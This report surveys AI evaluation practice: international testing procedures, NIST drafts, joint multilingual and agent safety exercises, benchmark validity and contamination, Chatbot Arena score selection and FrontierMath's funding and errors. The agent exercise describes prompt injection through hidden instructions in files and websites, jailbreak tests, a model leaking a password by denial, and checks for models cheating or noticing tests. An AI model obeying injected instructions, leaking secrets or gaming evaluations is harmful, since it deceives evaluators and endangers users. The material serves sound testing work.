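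Next, the evaluator defines the construct, the concept to be measured. It should be specific, such as "accuracy on graduate-level questions about organic synthesis" rather than "good at chemistry." The evaluator also records what the construct leaves out, such as laboratory safety, and tests different skills separately.

To choose a test, the evaluator surveys public benchmarks, notes what each is said to measure and reads some of the questions. A benchmark is unsuitable if both models get nearly everything right, if it has too few questions to tell them apart, or if its answers have probably leaked into training data. The Network also wants evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate the marking, since automation favours questions that a machine can mark easily, such as multiple-choice questions, which the company's researchers don't ask.

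The protocol specifies the remaining details, including the prompts, the settings and the scoring. The Network says that both models' answers must be marked in the same way, but the prompts may differ if the aim is to see each model at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap the other. If an AI system does the marking, people should check a representative sample of its marks.

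Evaluators can most easily mislead themselves during elicitation. If they try 30 prompts on the same questions and report the best score, that score partly reflects luck. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run.

On a small benchmark, this division makes the reported result less precise. GPQA-Diamond has 198 science questions, of which only 40 to 60 would be left for the reported result. With 50 questions, the ±4.9-point interval in the previous section's example would grow to almost ±10. The Network acknowledges in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tuning questions usually matters more. With a benchmark this small, it would make more sense to tune on a few dozen questions and keep the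 rest for the result.

The evaluator then runs a small trial, fixes any problems and starts the full run. The records should include every answer and score, the model version and the company hosting the model. Hosts may limit how much text a model can read at once, or round its internal numbers to save memory, so the same model can perform differently on two services.

Evaluators continue debugging throughout, reading transcripts to look for misunderstood instructions, unintended refusals, remarks by the model that it is being tested, and cheating, such as looking up the answers online. To catch a badly hosted model, they are supposed to run the exploratory questions and compare the results with scores from the developer or other testers. Five questions are far too few for this, because a model whose accuracy had fallen from 80% to 60% would still get at least four right about a third of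 the time.

A larger sample would solve that problem, but it would not remove the bias that arises when evaluators look hardest for mistakes in scores that differ from the developer's. These evaluators will tend to correct their results towards the developer's. That weakens the independence the client is paying for, so evaluators should apply the same checks when the scores agree.

### What the procedure leaves out

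The Network excludes tests of agents, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards), assessments that need specialist expertise, tests of a model's tendencies, and uplift studies. It also excludes building new tests and interpreting the results.

These exclusions cover most of the claims governments worry about. Testing a lab's claim that its model gives novices no meaningful help with a weapon requires an uplift study, and testing a claim that its safeguards will hold requires red-teaming. An evaluator who follows the whole procedure can say how accurately a model answers a certain kind of question, but a client should not take that as assurance that the model is safe.

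Some of the gaps are closing. NIST has drafted guidance on uplift studies, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces that the Network will work on agents next. Three members have also published papers on open questions. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it. Canada's institute argues for openness about aims and methods but would withhold dangerous test questions and details of successful attacks. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to ask first which results would change a decision, and to start with light tests.

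The lack of guidance on interpretation is harder to excuse. The Network does advise that a precisely defined construct limits what an evaluator may claim. But the chemical company's evaluator could follow every step and still write that the winning model is "expert-level" in chemistry, a claim the score would not support, as the previous section showed.

### NIST's drafts and the EU's Code

The Network based its document largely on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's procedure corresponds to the first two, so an evaluator also needs the third, and NIST AI 800-3 for the statistics. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to take account of research on the reliability of AI agents.

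NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, August 2026) describes a four-stage method for building a customized assessment. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) It is for an organization that doesn't yet know which tests it needs. The organization puts an AI system through "Events" and uses "Tools" to collect data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. A hospital could use the method to assess a diagnostic system's effect on its own wards, which no public benchmark can measure.

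The new method requires organizations to state their objectives before they decide what to measure. This order matters because, as a commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights warns, organizations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without proving that they assessed the right risk. But customization also means that two hospitals could each build a sensible assessment of the same product and get results that can't be compared.

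NIST also writes "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can turn into formal standards, including one on AI testing. It expects no more influence over the final testing standard than any ordinary contributor. NIST plans to keep the draft general because methods are changing so fast. A formal standard may therefore cover how to plan tests long before it covers how to carry them out.

Some of this has more force in Europe, where developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice accept the requirements of its safety chapter. The Network notes that Appendix 3 of that chapter requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Network's procedure helps with all three, but leaves difficult questions open.

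| Requirement | Helpful steps in the Network's procedure | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity (the score is not a product of faults in the test) | Separate questions for tuning and reporting; checks for bugs, cheating and marking errors | How many faults are too many? |
| External validity (the result holds in real use) | Realistic prompts and tasks; reporting signs that the model knew it was being tested | What if the model knows but doesn't mention it? |
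| Reproducibility (others can repeat the test) | Numbered versions of the code; full logs; a record of settings and host | What if the developer has changed or withdrawn the model? |

### A joint test in ten languages

The Network's joint testing exercises are AI's closest equivalent to the interlaboratory comparisons that laboratories use to check one another's physical measurements. In those comparisons, each laboratory measures the same object, such as a metal block, and the spread of the results shows how much to trust any one laboratory's figure.

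*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that ran up to February 2025. Every current member of the Network except the United States took part. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) reports that Australia's contribution drew on its national science agency, a university institute and several smaller organizations, so this government testing involved many people outside government.

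The team tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (here meaning attempts to get a model to ignore its instructions). A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and human annotators checked its verdicts and overrode those they disagreed with.

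On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of it. Defences against jailbreaking were weakest. English unexpectedly scored lower than several other languages on privacy.

The AI judge was less reliable. It disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and the rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%. It often passed responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one French test, a model refused to reveal a secret password but said that it was not "Delta012", which was the actual password, and the judge ruled that the model had kept the secret.

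Overall disagreement rates make such a judge look better than it is. Japan's institute published a full breakdown for 400 Japanese prompts. Human annotators found 81 of one model's responses unacceptable, and the judge caught only 41 of them. It disagreed with them about acceptability in just 10% of cases because most responses were harmless. For the other model, it missed 19 of 30 unacceptable responses.

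The Japanese team considered the judge promising as a screening tool because it never rejected a response that people had accepted. But a screening tool should catch nearly all bad responses, even if it also raises some false alarms, and this judge missed too many. It may have performed even worse than measured, because the annotators could see its verdicts while making their own.

Language differences are also hard to separate from the effects of translation. The Malay translation turned a prompt about forging handwriting into one about copying it, which sounds more innocent. Canada's institute used prompts written for Hong Kong but judged the answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where some of the prompts no longer tested anything malicious. In one part of the Japanese test, 62% of the outputs from certain models were in English.

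The exercise was limited as an interlaboratory comparison because Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while the other institutes mostly marked the answers in languages their staff knew. If Telugu scores differ from French scores, the annotators may be part of the reason. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses, so differences between annotators could account for less than a fifth.

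Only Japan and Australia repeated the tests independently, in Japanese and Mandarin. In Japan's run, which used automated marking, 63.7% of jailbreaking attempts in Japanese succeeded against one model, compared with 26.3% in English. In Singapore's run, which used human marking, about 50% of responses were acceptable in the weaker Japanese result. The two runs differed in both marking and computing set-up, so identifying which caused the gap would require tests that change only one of them at a time.

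It would also identify the models tested. Vij and colleagues say both models have 20 to 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That fits Gemma 2, which has 27 billion, but the downloadable Mistral Large has 123 billion.

### A joint test of agents

The same nine participants tested AI agents in a two-part exercise whose outline was published in July 2025. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led tests of hacking ability.

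The test for fraud and leaks gave two agents 156 tasks each in nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or website containing hidden malicious instructions (prompt injection). The rest were harmless but carelessly worded. For example, a user might ask the agent to email someone who shares a name with another contact, and a safe agent should ask which person the user means.

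The agents passed far less often than the chat models had, with average pass rates across languages of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. The models and tasks were different, so the drop does not measure how much more dangerous agents are. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has an uncertainty of about ±8 points. The better agent's pass rate was 57.1% in English and 47.4% in Farsi. That difference would not be statistically significant if the two sets of tasks were independent, though a paired comparison might detect one.

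The pass rate also mixes safety with competence, so an assurance report that quotes only that figure can make a lack of skill look like a safeguard. An agent that couldn't use its tools failed a carelessly worded task, but the same weakness could help it pass an injection test. Canada's institute found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at carrying them out in Farsi. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

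This time two AI judges marked the agents' work, and they disagreed with people on 15–36% and 23–41% of tasks, depending on the language. Seah and colleagues suggest that agents are harder to judge than chatbots, which is plausible because one judge had to follow every step an agent took. But after complaints about the earlier exercise, the organizers had also moved the judges' verdicts out of the annotators' main worksheet. Some of the extra disagreement may have arisen because the annotators were marking more independently.

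France's institute found a simple improvement when it tried out instructions that didn't ask the judges to work out whether a task was malicious. The original instructions made them do this before marking the task, although the testers already knew the answer. Judges sometimes got it wrong, for instance by treating a transfer of money from stolen accounts as harmless.

The hacking tests came closest to a real interlaboratory comparison. UK AISI, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 40 professional-level challenges from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from Intercode. Each institute first ran the same baseline to check that the set-ups matched. Then they changed one setting at a time, usually with ten attempts per task. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the AI Office's role.

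Most changes made little difference. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, and the agent solved almost no additional tasks when its text limit was doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments). "Model E" did significantly worse at higher temperatures, but "Model F" did not. The report's closing recommendations swap the two models, apparently by mistake.

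These results are useful for planning tests of similar models, but only two models were tested and the intervals were wide. The finding on token allowances is especially unlikely to last. The Network's later guidance cites work by UK AISI in which larger allowances did raise success rates on hacking tasks, and Seah and colleagues warn that a low allowance could hide what more capable models can do.

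### Shared software and shared mistakes

Much of this work runs on two free toolkits, UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. They send questions to models, handle errors, keep logs and include many public benchmarks. Singapore used Moonshot for both exercises and published the multilingual test on it. In the hacking tests, UK AISI suggested code that translated each model's messages and tool calls into Inspect's standard format. The team also used a version of Cybench that the US centre had written, though the United States did not otherwise take part in the exercise.

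Shared software removes much of the accidental variation between evaluations. An evaluator in Nairobi can run the same questions with the same scoring code as one in London, and a third party can inspect the logs. But sharing software also makes shared errors harder to notice. In one Intercode task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Every institute that used the task would have got the same wrong answer, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm it.

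The team found the error by reading transcripts. A keyword search found signs of test-environment faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Those attempts might have failed anyway, but the figures are high enough that evaluators should inspect the environment before treating a low score as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

### Can AI have reference standards?

Britain's metrology institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), announced in January 2026 that it would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement to help get trustworthy assurance tools to market faster. According to the government's procurement notice on Find a Tender, the contract is worth £10.5 million before tax and runs from April 2026 to March 2030. The government awarded it to NPL without competition, on the grounds that there was no reasonable alternative supplier.

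That is about £2.6 million a year, a modest sum for a centre with such a wide remit. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the programme for an event on 10 November, lists three areas of work: the science of AI testing, help for companies that develop or try out assurance methods, and coordination between the organizations involved. It also lists talks on "measurement protocols", which NPL presents as a way to turn general frameworks into something a tester can use.

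The argument for involving metrologists rests on traceability. A shop's scales are traceable if somebody calibrated them against a weight, somebody else calibrated that weight against a more accurate one, and so on up to the national standard, with a stated uncertainty at every step. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* proposes tracing AI results in the same way, following data and its uncertainty from the original measurement through the algorithm to the final result. National institutes could also supply reference datasets. They are independent of the companies whose products they would test, and they already have an international system for comparing results.

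This works best where an AI system processes physical measurements. NPL has worked with European partners on AI for heart recordings, mammograms, wearable sensors and pollen classification. PTB, NPL's German counterpart, has released PTB-XL, a public collection of more than 20,000 heart recordings that researchers use to train and test diagnostic software. The electrical signal in such recordings can be traced to a physical standard, but the diagnosis attached to it can't, because it depends on a cardiologist's judgement.

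France's metrology institute, LNE, is one of the public bodies that make up INESIA, the French member of the Network. The people who run the joint tests of general-purpose models can therefore draw on LNE's experience, although those tests have no reference standard either.

Some industrial measurements work without a natural unit, which is one answer to the objection that "harmfulness" and "reasoning" have no unit and no national standard at the top of the calibration chain. In a Rockwell hardness test, a machine presses a standard tip into metal with a standard force, and the depth of the dent gives the hardness. The procedure defines the quantity, and laboratories check their machines on blocks of known hardness.

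AI testing could copy this. A national institute could choose a downloadable model, run a fixed test on it many times and publish the expected score with its uncertainty. Any evaluator could then run the same test on the model, and a score outside the expected range would reveal a problem with the evaluator's set-up. This check would not depend on the company under examination, as comparison with a developer's own figures does. It would have helped in the language exercise, where the Japanese results differed and nobody could say why.

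Such a reference would make scores comparable but would not make them valid. For judgements of harm, it would also need agreed verdicts on sample responses, and the exercises show that such agreement is hard to reach across languages and legal systems.

A public AI test would also become less useful as a reference over time, because it gets easier once its questions enter training data, whereas a steel block is unchanged by manufacturers studying it. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation avoids this by testing models on data that developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But if only NIST has the data, no other laboratory can check its results. National institutes could share hidden tests among themselves and replace them regularly, which would cost more than publishing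 a benchmark once.

NPL acknowledges that metrology's thoroughness can make it slow, that national institutes have far less money and staff than large technology companies, and that most lack expertise in the social effects of AI. It also thinks others should do most of the continuing checks on whether AI products meet their requirements. That leaves metrologists with the narrower task of finding out how much of the difference between two scores comes from the models and how much from the laboratories, which they are well suited to do.

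## Benchmarks: who builds them and how well they hold up

Most evaluators, including those who follow the Network's procedure, use tests that somebody else wrote, for years usually a university group. Stanford's HELM (2022) ran 30 language models through one common set of tests when developers still mostly picked their own. GPQA (2023), led from New York University, has 448 science questions that skilled people from other fields mostly got wrong even with internet access. SWE-bench (2023), led from Princeton, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source software project and runs the project's own tests on the model's fix.

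These benchmarks are now mostly out of date. The best model solved about 2% of SWE-bench when the benchmark came out. By the end of 2025, the best models solved about 80% of a cleaned-up version that OpenAI published, and correctly answered more than 90% of GPQA-Diamond. A model that scores 92% on GPQA-Diamond has missed 16 of its 198 questions, and the answer key may be wrong on some of those. The test can still show that a small model is weaker than a large one, but it can no longer rank the best models, a problem benchmark builders call saturation.

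Other builders have more money than a university group. MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include companies that sell chatbots, published AILuminate in December 2024. It grades chatbots on their responses to prompts in 12 hazard categories, and MLCommons keeps about half the prompts secret. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and Scale AI worked with the US centre to build the chemistry test DualChem.

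AI labs also write their own benchmarks. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces MedChemBench, 99 problems in medicinal chemistry drawn from 117 papers and patents. Most of them give the model what researchers knew at some point in a project and ask it to explain results, compare compounds or predict what later experiments found. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the credit. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earned 83.3%, but that average combines 95.4% for reconstructing molecules with only about half for choosing compounds and predicting their properties, according to Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that a high score does not show that a model can discover drugs. The company also chose the problems and the scoring, and all eleven models it tested were its own, so the results don't help a buyer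 compare suppliers.

Labs rely on outside tests for some of their safety arguments. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from Meta, uses WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about potentially harmful knowledge in biology and chemistry. The model scored 78.1% on biology (±2.3 points) and 64.6% on chemistry (±4.5), no better than comparable models that anyone can download. This supports the claim that releasing the model adds little risk, but does not show that the overall risk is low.

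### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well researchers justify their benchmarks. The Oxford-led team began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 by using a language model to screen out papers that did not fit. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining papers and kept 445. The experts then recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, how its builders had chosen the tasks and scored the answers, and what the builders claimed based on the results.

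| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Reuses material from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The 16.0% is the easiest figure to trust, because a reader can see whether a paper has error bars. Other figures depend more on judgement, such as the finding that 47.8% of the definitions were contested. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so different experts might well have produced somewhat different percentages.

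The review also counts papers without considering how widely their benchmarks are used, so a benchmark that every lab reports counts as much as one that nobody has run since it was presented at a conference. As Bean and colleagues acknowledge, the review leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, which make up a good deal of what labs and governments now rely on.

Their eight recommendations are to define the concept, keep other skills out of the score, choose representative tasks, explain the limits of reused data, prepare for leaks into training data, use statistics, analyse the errors and justify the claim of validity. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

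Bean and colleagues tried their checklist on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose builders have described it as a probe of "informal reasoning". They judged it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, with a large and varied set of questions, but they would have separated reading comprehension from reasoning and had models submit a formula so that arithmetic slips did not count. They were less comfortable with the use of its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

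Comparing a benchmark with other tests can help to check such a claim, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does this for 56 benchmarks. This is easier with results for individual questions, which the Stanford AIMS Lab publishes in tables with a row for each model and a column for each question.

### Keeping the questions out of the training data

Contamination means that a model was trained on a benchmark's contents or something very close to them. It can happen without cheating, because developers train on enormous amounts of text from the web, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the answers. Models score significantly lower on newly written questions similar to GSM8K's than on GSM8K itself, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. They also describe a slower process, in which developers keep whatever techniques raise the score until their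 methods fit the test, even though no model was trained on it.

Another problem with benchmarks built from published research is that the model may have read the paper that contains the answer. OpenAI could not rule this out for MedChemBench. Scale AI's *SciPredict*, which asks models to predict the results of real experiments, reduces the risk by using only papers that appeared after 31 March 2025. This protection weakens as newer models are trained on later data. By late October 2026, the most recent model Epoch AI had tested on one of its own benchmarks had training data up to June 2026.

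Benchmarks last longer when their data is kept secret. In July, NIST (2026) published a road map for its AI Technology Evaluation, which asks organizations for datasets that nobody else can access, each with a task to perform on it. Developers submit their models, NIST runs them in a closed environment, and the public gets the scores with a measure of uncertainty. For example, a hospital network with unusual records could find out how the leading models handle them without giving the records to any developer.

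The programme is still very small. It opened with three tests, on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos, and with results from a single model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks but has set no dates. Keeping the test data secret removes one reason to distrust a score, but NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on so few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones.

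DualChem also uses held-out data, this time for a security question. FedScoop reports that the government chose the subject after Scale asked which areas of national security to start with. Reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked the 600 questions. DualChem uses realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous, whereas earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests, which models can learn to recognise. The best score is about 67%, so the benchmark is far from saturated. The models also differed considerably from the experts in how serious they judged the questions to be.

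Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. The argument is good, but it is also a sales pitch, because Scale wants to build more of these tests. Fenkell offered to repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about and leave officials to interpret the results and decide what to do.

Keeping test questions secret has two weaknesses. First, a tester who uses a model on its developer's servers has to send it the questions, so one round of testing can reveal them to every company involved. Contracts can forbid the companies to keep the questions, but outsiders cannot see whether they comply. NIST's arrangement, in which the developer hands over the model, is safer. Second, outsiders cannot check the questions and answers for mistakes. If the best model misses a third of DualChem's questions,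 a reader has to trust Scale and the US centre that the answer key is right. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks that arise when evaluators hide part of their tests, and gives Scale as an example.

### Chatbot Arena and the best of 27

A leaderboard can also stay ahead of the training data by letting the public supply new questions every day. On Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as an academic project, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

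P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Excluding ties, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, and an 11-point lead means winning just under 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, held between January 2024 and April 2025 and involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few companies had tested many unreleased versions at once under false names and could publish the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

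Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if the versions are equally good. If all 27 have the same true rating and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest measured rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

Arena's *Our response* disputes the size of the effect. The paper's most striking figure, a gain of over 100 points, came from a simulation whose spread the researchers chose. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks towards zero as people vote on the released model. Arena has the stronger argument on this point, because new votes average out luck.

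They do not correct for a version that is really better at winning votes but no better at anything else. A company with 27 attempts can find out whether visitors like longer answers, more flattery or more emoji, and release the version they prefer. Arena replied that any sizeable gain must reflect a real improvement in the model, which assumes that visitors vote for what users need. Meta's Llama 4 entry shows how much the two can differ. Arena's operators said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a customized model optimized for human preference. They added the public version to the site and released more than 2,000 contests for inspection.

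Several of the other disputes are smaller than they look:

- Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models had received 8.9% of the data. Arena answered that open models made up 40.9%. But the paper counts models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7%, and the two together come to 38.6%.
- Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate, from 23.5% to 49.9%. That was on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, and Arena is right that it does not show the same gain on the live site. It does show that the data is useful for passing tests of this kind.
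- Arena denied having an "unstated policy", because it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. Yet it also promised that a future version would explicitly say that providers may test several variants.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the study after noticing that one of its models appeared less often than its rivals'. The paper discloses this. Arena pointed out that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, though the researchers say they launched private variants to measure the advantage of private testing. Arena depends on the large companies to supply the models that visitors come to see.

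LMArena, as the site was then called, did change its rules. Under its September 2025 policy, a model tested in private keeps a preliminary score until enough people have voted on the released version. The site also lists every model it has retired, whereas Singh and colleagues had counted 205 that disappeared without notice. But providers can still withdraw an unreleased model, and only they see its score. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score permanently and limit private versions to perhaps three at a time. Willison, a software developer, found the operators' original reply disappointing because it did not address this point. The criticism still applies, since the scores of the discarded versions would show the public how much a provider searched before picking the winner.

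### Who owned FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, after older mathematics tests had stopped separating the leading models. More than 60 mathematicians helped produce original, previously unpublished problems, and the best models solved fewer than 2% of them, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Every problem has an answer that a computer can check, so nobody has to mark proofs.

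Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms on which OpenAI funded the benchmark. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to them and their solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed written permission to share the questions with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for this before the benchmark launched, but received it only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model in December. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but did not explain who owned the problems and who could read them until critics raised the matter.

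Many of the mathematicians had not known either, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying. In a comment under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch conceded that it should have insisted on being open with them as a condition of the deal. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

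Besiroglu offered a better safeguard, a hold-out set that OpenAI had not seen. But Epoch said in its fuller statement that it was still finalizing the set, and that OpenAI would get those 50 problems without the solutions. So when OpenAI announced a record on FrontierMath, nobody had a finished hold-out set to check it against.

That record was a score above 25% for o3. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published its own result, about 10%, on 18 April 2025. *Nobody's perfect OpenAI o3 o4 reasoning models have some kinks* quotes Epoch's explanation for the gap: OpenAI may have used better supporting software, let the model compute for longer, or tested it on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later 290.

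The choice of problems cannot explain the whole gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's. Epoch's score of 10% on 290 problems means the released model solved about 29. If the larger set contains the smaller set of 180, and all 29 were in the smaller set, the model would still have scored only 16% on it. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from computing power. OpenAI had said that its figure came from "aggressive" settings, so both scores could be correct, but only Epoch's described the model that customers could use. Epoch had also published a score less than half that of OpenAI, its funder, which is some evidence that the funding did not control what it reported.

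Later results allow a partial check on whether OpenAI's access to FrontierMath raised its scores. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, the original set, and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch added in 2025, it has 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. If memorised answers had helped, its models should do worse on the rest.

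| GPT-5.4 Pro's score | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. On Tiers 1–3, the 95% interval for the advantage runs from roughly −5 to +25 points, so the comparison would miss a fairly large effect. Tier 4 is the cleaner test because Epoch withholds the problems as well as the answers, and a company with only the problems could hire mathematicians to solve them. Results for an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also show no sign of an advantage. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* found that five of the eight Tier 4 problems the model solved at least once were in the held-out part, compared with about three expected by chance.

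So there is little sign that OpenAI gained from its access, but the access made it harder for everyone else to know that. For more than a year, people had only a promise and a partial hold-out set as grounds for trusting the scores. An ordinary contract could have kept the answers from OpenAI, the company with the most to gain from them.

### From 5% to 97.6%

FrontierMath also shows that errors can go unnoticed when a benchmark's problems are kept secret. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total was higher after mathematicians checked the problems. The second version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

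量子位 reports that OpenAI found more errors than expected in the benchmark during its own testing. Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems, and had mathematicians check them one by one. OpenAI's access as the funder seems to have helped correct the benchmark, which is awkward for anyone who wants strict independence. But other outsiders could have found the same mistakes if Epoch had given them access, and a small group of auditors with no models of their own would have been a better choice than a customer.

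Tier 4 lasted 14 months. University mathematicians and postdoctoral researchers had built most of its 50 problems from research projects of a few weeks each. When it launched on 11 July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The models had solved three problems between them, relying on assumptions they had not properly justified. Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The score corresponds to 40 out of 41 problems, because two of the 43 surviving problems are public and do not count. The model also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while this solution was close to Pantone's own.

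The two scores come from different versions of the test, but this has little effect on the comparison. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems. If the early models had been marked only on the other 31 and had still solved two or three, they would have scored under 10%. The errors mattered more for high-scoring models, since even a perfect model could have lost a third of its marks to a faulty answer key.

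A correct answer also doesn't always mean the model did the intended work. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the reasoning. Epoch permits literature searches, as most mathematicians would. The solution counts fully as evidence that the model is useful, but much less as evidence that it can reason originally.

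Some questions remain useful even as a benchmark saturates. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to find which tasks still distinguish between models. Many no longer did, but a harder group did, and recent progress was concentrated in that group. These harder tasks are also thought to matter most for real risks. An evaluator who reports only the average would therefore understate progress on them, because the average includes easy questions that models have already solved.

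### Problems without an answer key

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes Epoch's successor benchmark, a set of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom selected them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

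A 3% success rate is consistent with AI having solved so many famous problems this year, because companies announce their successes and seldom disclose their failures. The public therefore doesn't know how many problems AI tried. Companies also often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. Adamczewski and Bloom can measure a success rate because they fix the problems and the budget in advance and report every result. Their budget was $300 a problem, and a lab willing to spend far more might do much better.

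Open problems have no answer key that could leak or contain errors, and Lean checks the proofs. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that when a group of mathematicians tested AI on written proofs instead, they had to pay experts, who spent two days at Harvard going through the answers. Lean removes that expense, but people still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

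Epoch AI has also changed how it sells access. For another set of unsolved problems, in *FrontierMath*, it offers every customer the solution-checking programs on the same terms. Epoch still takes money from the companies it tests, but no customer gets an advantage over the others.

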